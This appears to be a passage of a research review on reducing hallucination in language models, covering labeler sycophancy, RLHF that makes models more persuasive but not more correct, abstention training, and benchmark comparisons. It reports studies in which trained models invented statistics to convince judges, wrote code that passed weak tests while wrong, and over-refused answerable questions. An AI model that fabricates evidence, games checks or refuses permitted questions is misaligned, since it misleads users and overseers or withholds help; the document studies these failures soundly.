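Labelers may also fail to notice when a model agrees with something false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features. They then used those features to predict which answer the labelers had chosen. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and labelers also favored truthful answers.

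In a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. The brevity of the corrections may account for some of this, because the model usually gave the higher score to a correction that also explained the mistake. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time.

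Five crowd workers without internet access also judged each pair of replies, which consisted of a persuasive false reply and a correction with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the replies were addressed to somebody else, the workers' mistakes are more likely to have come from not knowing which reply was true than from being flattered. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by generating 4,096 false replies to each prompt and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

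The same study has evidence that labelers' preferences are a useful but imperfect guide to the truth. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from a model and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best. The more answers there were to choose from, the less often the chosen one repeated a user's mistake or accepted a user's wrong suggestion. A version of the reward model prompted to favor truthfulness did better still.

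*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and reaches a more limited conclusion about sycophancy. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Some of the labelers' apparent preference for agreement may therefore come from correctly rewarding answers that agreed with users who were right.

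### More convincing but no more correct

If a reward model favors answers that merely look right, using it to train a language model could produce errors that people find harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect in two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs.

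The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on general user preferences and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who check programs often write only a few simple tests. Then 35 readers judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

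| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and one reader accepted an answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the students' own tests despite being wrong.

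In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the original paper's question-answering experiment. The reward model never saw the passage. The software also cut the passages shown to the model in training, leaving 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. Wen told them that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either, but the three replied that those judges had other sources of information.

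For their ICLR blog post, they supplied the full passages to both models, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. With the reward based on general preferences, accuracy rose during training from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study, the training with the other reward model or the programming experiment, though they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

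The original question-answering results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. They are better understood as an accidental test of what happens when neither the model nor its judge has the facts. Neither could learn to favor the right answer, so training could improve only how the model's arguments sounded. The corrected run is good evidence of what happens when both can read the source. Training then made the model much more accurate, even though the reward came from general user preferences rather than an answer key.

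### Giving labelers evidence

Labelers who lack a fact can look it up, but this is expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), verifying a single claim from scratch cost about $7.50. At that price, comparing four biographies with twenty claims each would cost $600. Evidence can be reused, however. When two more people relabeled 50 of the claims using the passage that the original annotators had found, all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. (They would also have agreed if the passage had misled all of them in the same way.)

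Developers can also let labelers abstain. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators saw the correct answer next to the two responses and could choose "both bad / cannot judge." This option helps only if people use it at the right times. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) uses data from ten annotators who each saw 2,999 consumer complaints and could decline to classify them. They labeled about 97% of the complaints that were easiest according to a statistical model and 83% of the hardest.

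AI can do some of the research. Jain and colleagues built a model that searched the web and judged whether each of the Gemini sentences was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed with the majority. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the human raters' majority vote instead.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
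| Single human raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI with search | 87.7% |
| AI, with humans judging the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with humans shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences went to the human raters under this scheme. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' unassisted majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, so the raters improved accuracy even though the AI was more accurate overall.

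Showing raters only the search results and quotations from web pages raised their individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy further when the AI was right, to between 84% and 86%, but made raters less accurate than unassisted ones when it was wrong. Overall, this fuller help did not significantly improve accuracy.

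The benefit of assistance also faded in a later round, in which practiced raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help. On the low-confidence sentences, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced it. These experiments measured the accuracy of labels on single sentences. No model was trained on the improved labels, so the results can't show how much such training would have reduced hallucination.

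### AI labelers

A developer can also leave all the judging to AI. This is cheaper, but AI judges have some of the same weaknesses as human ones. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI judges favored longer answers and answers without expressions of uncertainty. A reward based on such judgments could discourage a model from saying "I don't know", just as ratings from hurried crowd workers do. The judge may also have learned from much the same text as the model it judges, and so lack the same facts.

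An AI judge, like a person, can be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study of two small judges that gave highly repeatable scores but agreed only weakly with a panel of human raters. It also cites evidence that several small judges from different model families can match human raters better than one large judge. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, as judges from different families may.

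Tools can give the judge information that neither model has stored. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers at Cambridge and Apple gave AI labelers web search and code execution for comparing pairs of answers. The tools often, but not always, improved the labelers' accuracy on long factual answers, mathematics and difficult programming problems.

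### When the model knows more than its labelers

Better research tools help most when the labeler lacks something that is easy to look up. A different problem arises when a model can judge a question better than the people available to label it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five annotators were right on 60% of test pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 80% when trained on correct labels, but did much worse when trained on the annotators' labels. The annotators' labels never contradicted one another, so a check for logical consistency would not have revealed how inaccurate they were.

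The researchers' remedy is to have a base model label its own training examples. A search procedure looks for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × P − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Without the second term, labeling every claim "true" could earn a high score. A typical contradiction is calling two different answers to the same mathematics problem correct.

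On the blog posts, the model's own labels worked as well as correct ones. The same was true for the larger Llama model on TruthfulQA, where the task was to judge whether given answers were correct. On a set of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, the model's own labels worked better than labels from individual crowd workers.

The researchers also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model built from its own labels and one with a reward model built from Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two performed about equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison does not directly measure how often either one hallucinated.

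This approach can recover a judgment the base model can already make. It fails if the model cannot infer what the labels are about. When the researchers secretly decided that the better poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. Facts missing from the model pose a similar problem. A model with four candidate years for the Ostrey museum can label "1972" as true and the other three as false without contradicting itself, but the label would still be a guess.

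## Training a model to answer only what it knows

Developers can't teach a model every fact, but they can match its training to the facts it already has. Nobody has a list of those facts, so the methods below start by testing the model. Developers then use the results to rewrite demonstrations, rank the model's own answers, or reward it for abstaining.

### Rewriting answers the model gets wrong

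*R-Tuning* (2023) starts with ordinary questions and their correct answers. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ask the model each question and sort the questions by whether it answers correctly. A version called R-Tuning-R replaces the correct answer with a refusal wherever the model was wrong. The main version keeps every correct answer and adds a statement of whether the model is sure. If the model answers "1972" to the question about the Ostrey Button Museum and the correct answer is "1974", R-Tuning-R trains it to say that it doesn't know, while the main version trains it to say "1974" and add that it is unsure.

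R-Tuning-R removes the mismatch that Gao described, because the training answer no longer contains a fact the model lacks. The main version of R-Tuning removes only the unwarranted confidence. It still trains the model on unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues found can damage its recall of known ones.

LLaMA models trained with R-Tuning-R refused unanswerable questions at a very high rate, while models with ordinary fine-tuning rarely did. But the procedure uses a single answer to test whether a model knows something, which is a rough measure. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of the questions right by guessing, and the procedure then trains it to keep answering those. The procedure can also train a model to withhold a fact it knows, if the model gets that fact wrong under one wording of the question.

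Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a procedure that samples several answers to each question:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer agrees with the passage and whether it is informative.
5. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training answer.

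No labeler has to know the answer, and the questions are about facts the model has had a chance to learn. But if the passage is false, the procedure can count a correct answer as wrong. Meta also collected a limited set of human-labeled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

Training the model to refuse only questions it consistently gets wrong preserves facts it recalls only sometimes, but it also leaves many guesses in place. The Ostrey model gives the right year 30% of the time. The chance that eight sampled answers are all wrong is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the procedure would seldom assign a refusal to this question. If the model were guessing evenly among 365 possible birthdays, all eight would be wrong about 98% of the time. The procedure is therefore much better at detecting guesses among many candidates than guesses among a few.

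A later test is consistent with the refusal training having had some effect. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models to describe people, places and other subjects, and sorted their replies into accurate, hallucinated and abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the subjects accurately. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

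### Ranking a model's answers by their facts

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues trained models to prefer the more accurate of their own long answers, such as biographies. They sampled several answers to the same request, split each answer into claims, and scored it by how many of those claims were judged true. They then paired the answers and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.

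Lin and colleagues built pairs this way for one of their comparisons. They took ten biographies of each of 495 people, which gives 45 possible pairs per person, and discarded ties.

Tian and colleagues checked claims either by comparing them with Wikipedia or by turning each claim into a question, asking the model it repeatedly, and using the agreement among the answers as the score. The second method needs no reference text, but it gives a high score to a misconception that the model repeats every time.

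They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model without building a separate reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × (Δw − Δl))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each Δ is the change in the logarithm of that answer's probability since training began, and β sets how strongly a change counts. At the start both changes are 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, if Δw rises to 5 and Δl falls to −5, the loss falls to about 0.31.

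This training reduced the share of false claims by 58% in biographies and by 40% in answers to medical questions, compared with Llama 2 7B Chat, which was trained with ordinary RLHF. The model also never has to imitate facts that only a labeler knew, and labelers can't reward a persuasive invention that they failed to check.

The scoring can still reward a lucky guess. If one sampled biography gives the correct date, 1974, and another gives 1972, the first scores higher, even though the model had no better basis for it. Over many pairs, however, the scoring discourages guesses that are less likely to be right than the biography's other claims are on average. Suppose seven of a biography's ten claims are true. Adding a date with a 30% chance of being right lowers the expected score from 70% to about 66%. If only two of the ten were true, adding the same date would raise the expected score.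 A model can also improve its score by leaving out obscure facts that a reader might want.

The better of two answers may still contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes those more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) checks each sentence and excludes from training the false ones in the preferred answer and the true ones in the rejected answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's factuality score from 49.2% to 77.5% on test questions like those used in training. On biographies, which were not in the training set, it rose only from 30.3% to 39.4%.

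### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. As in penalty scoring, answering has a higher expected score than expressing uncertainty only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. The paper compares this with the usual automatic check, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else.

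The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The next table shows how far each kind of answer scores above or below the average in two invented groups of eight answers.

| Answers in the group | Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
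|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 3 abstentions, 4 wrong | Right or not | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1 right, 3 abstentions, 4 wrong | TruthRL | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 3 abstentions, 5 wrong | Right or not | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 abstentions, 5 wrong | TruthRL | – | +0.625 | −0.375 |

Under the usual check, a single right answer in a group discourages abstention, and no group encourages it. In the experiment, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under this check, while a substantial share of abstentions remained with the three-way reward. The arithmetic shows that, under the three-way reward, a group discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, although *TruthRL* says that one right answer is enough.

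Reasoning models often learn from the usual check, which seems to make them abstain less. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested models on math problems made unanswerable, for example by leaving out information. Standard reinforcement learning reduced refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. *AbstentionBench* found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, a smaller but broader effect.

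Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data restored much of the lost refusal behavior, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The gain also extended to some factual questions. That is encouraging, because a model can notice that a problem omits a number just by reading the prompt, which is different from noticing that it has never learned a museum's opening date.

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-way reward can drive a model into an "abstention trap." Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which makes abstention more likely. If the model starts to abstain every time, all its responses earn the same reward, so nothing pushes it back toward answering.

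A milder penalty does not prevent this. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. In the group with three abstentions and five wrong answers, each abstention scores about +1.29 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 0.1, because the smaller penalty shrinks the difference and the spread by the same factor. *KARL* instead adjusts the reward to what the model appears to know.

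Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also vary the reward for abstaining, using agreement among the model's answers as a sign of confidence. Their method had the best balance between missed and unnecessary abstentions in five of the six categories of *AbstentionBench*, without reducing accuracy, but it beat the fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

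These methods train the model on its own attempts, so it no longer learns to imitate the certainty of labelers who know more than it does. They still depend on an answer key. If the key wrongly gives 1972 for the Ostrey museum, a model that knows the correct year loses a point for answering "1974" and may learn to abstain. Most requests also have no short answer that a program can check.

### Refusing too much

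Some refusals have little to do with missing knowledge, such as those Kang and colleagues' model learned from randomly placed abstentions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that a prompt's wording alone can also cause such refusals. On one set of questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 76.5% of the time. When the researchers added "Unknown" to the answer options, the model chose it 38.6% of the time and its accuracy fell to 54.1%.

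Wrong answers fell too, from 23.5% to about 7.3%. The model lost about 22 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 16 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the model's score falls from 53 to about 47. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the score rises from 6 to about 32. On an easier set, where the model had been right 98.8% of the time, it chose the extra option on 0.2% of questions. The researchers conclude that the presence of the extra option, rather than its meaning, triggered much of the abstention.

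Released models also abstain often. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model gpt-oss-20b declined to answer between 49% and 56% of the questions. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model should at least tell users where they could find the answer.

### Documents and search

When a model has the museum's leaflet in its prompt, it only needs to find the date there and report it correctly, so the task depends on faithfulness to the leaflet rather than prior knowledge. A labeler with the same leaflet can judge the answer without knowing more than the model. This removes much of the knowledge mismatch and makes automatic checking easier. For example, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds preference pairs using several automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source, then trains on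 them with DPO.

Supplying the right text can nearly eliminate some errors, as it did when Hu and colleagues gave models the scientists' profiles. Retrieval is less reliable in practice, since the retrieved documents may omit the fact, describe someone else or contain an error. Lin and colleagues' model still got many claims wrong when it used retrieved documents to write biographies.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model must already understand the acronyms and context in a question to search for the answer efficiently. It also has to recognize when it needs to search. It may skip a necessary search if it is too confident, or look up facts it already knows if it is too cautious.

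Training a model to abstain can help even if users never see it abstain, because the uncertainty that would have led it to answer "I don't know" can trigger a search instead. Once the search returns a document, the model has to judge separately whether the document answers the question.

Some tests of professional work now check for unfaithful claims. In a set of 120 legal tasks that the company Harvey developed, graders compare each piece of work with the documents supplied. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, work that meets every other requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

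### Current models

Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and their AA-Omniscience test gives the clearest comparison of what current models do without search. It originally had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. With c right answers, p partly right, i wrong and a abstentions, the three measures are

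accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are false. The net score deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025.

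In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected others. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores on this version, v1.1, are 2 points lower on average. The next table gives v1.1 results, some of them from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's accuracy are calculated from the published figures.

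| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's newest models. Astra's accuracy is second only to Fable's. If that puts Astra's accuracy between 65% and 79%, it answers roughly 12% to 20% of all the questions incorrectly.

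Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, had the lowest hallucination rate yet in the company's internal tests of its Antigravity coding tool, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report does not give the rate, and neither does Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), which ranks Neon third for overall ability.

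Fable's results reflect more than one model, because another Claude model answers when Fable's safeguards block a question. For an earlier version, Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that 9% of AA-Omniscience questions went to another model.

None of these figures estimates how often a model is wrong in everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard and the models can't search, which should make errors more common than in many real conversations. But the test prompt also encourages models to abstain, and users' prompts rarely do.

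Developers have reduced wrong answers in different ways. In November 2025 the top model was Claude Opus 4.1. It answered 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly, a hallucination rate of about 49%. A year later, Fable 5.2 was wrong far less often, although its hallucination rate was higher. It improved by getting more questions right rather than by abstaining on more of those it would have missed. Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. The Decoder reports that its net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, although its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

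OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra abstains much more often than its GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Given Astra's 63% accuracy on the original test, wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%. A model can therefore abstain much more often without losing overall accuracy, though Astra may have learned enough new facts to make up for some right answers it now withholds.

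Google's Argon answered 50% of the original questions correctly, 5 points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its hallucination rate was only 15%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it a net score of 42, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 43. Carbon then recovered the lost accuracy and abstained less. These comparisons are between finished models, so they can't show which training methods caused the differences.

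### How the denominator changes the ranking

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 change places depending on how one counts wrong answers. Out of every 100 questions, Fable gets 79 right. Its net score of 67 means that right answers outnumber wrong ones by 67, so 12 are wrong. For Opus, the published figures are a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If it gets c questions right, half of the remaining 100 − c are wrong, so

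c − 0.5 × (100 − c) = 48

which gives about 65.3 right and 17.3 wrong.

| Measure | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 12 / 100 = 12% | 17.3 / 100 = 17% | Fable |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 12 / 21 = 57% | 17.3 / 34.7 = 50% | Opus |

The published figures are rounded, but not by enough to change the order on either measure. Fable gives fewer false answers because it misses fewer questions. When it does miss one, it is more likely than Opus to give a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

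The first measure matters to a user who asks questions like those in the test, because it gives the chance of receiving a false answer. The second better shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, which matters to someone whose questions are mostly obscure. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because the two models miss different questions, and the ones Fable misses may be harder to recognize as unknown.

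Very low hallucination rates also don't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%.

The choice between Fable and Gemini 4 Carbon depends more on how much harm a wrong answer does. With 1 point deducted for each wrong answer, Fable leads by 67 to 54. With 3 points deducted, the two are nearly level, at about 43 and 44. With 9 points deducted, Carbon scores about 16 and Fable −29, so a user would do better with no answers at all than with Fable's unchecked answers.
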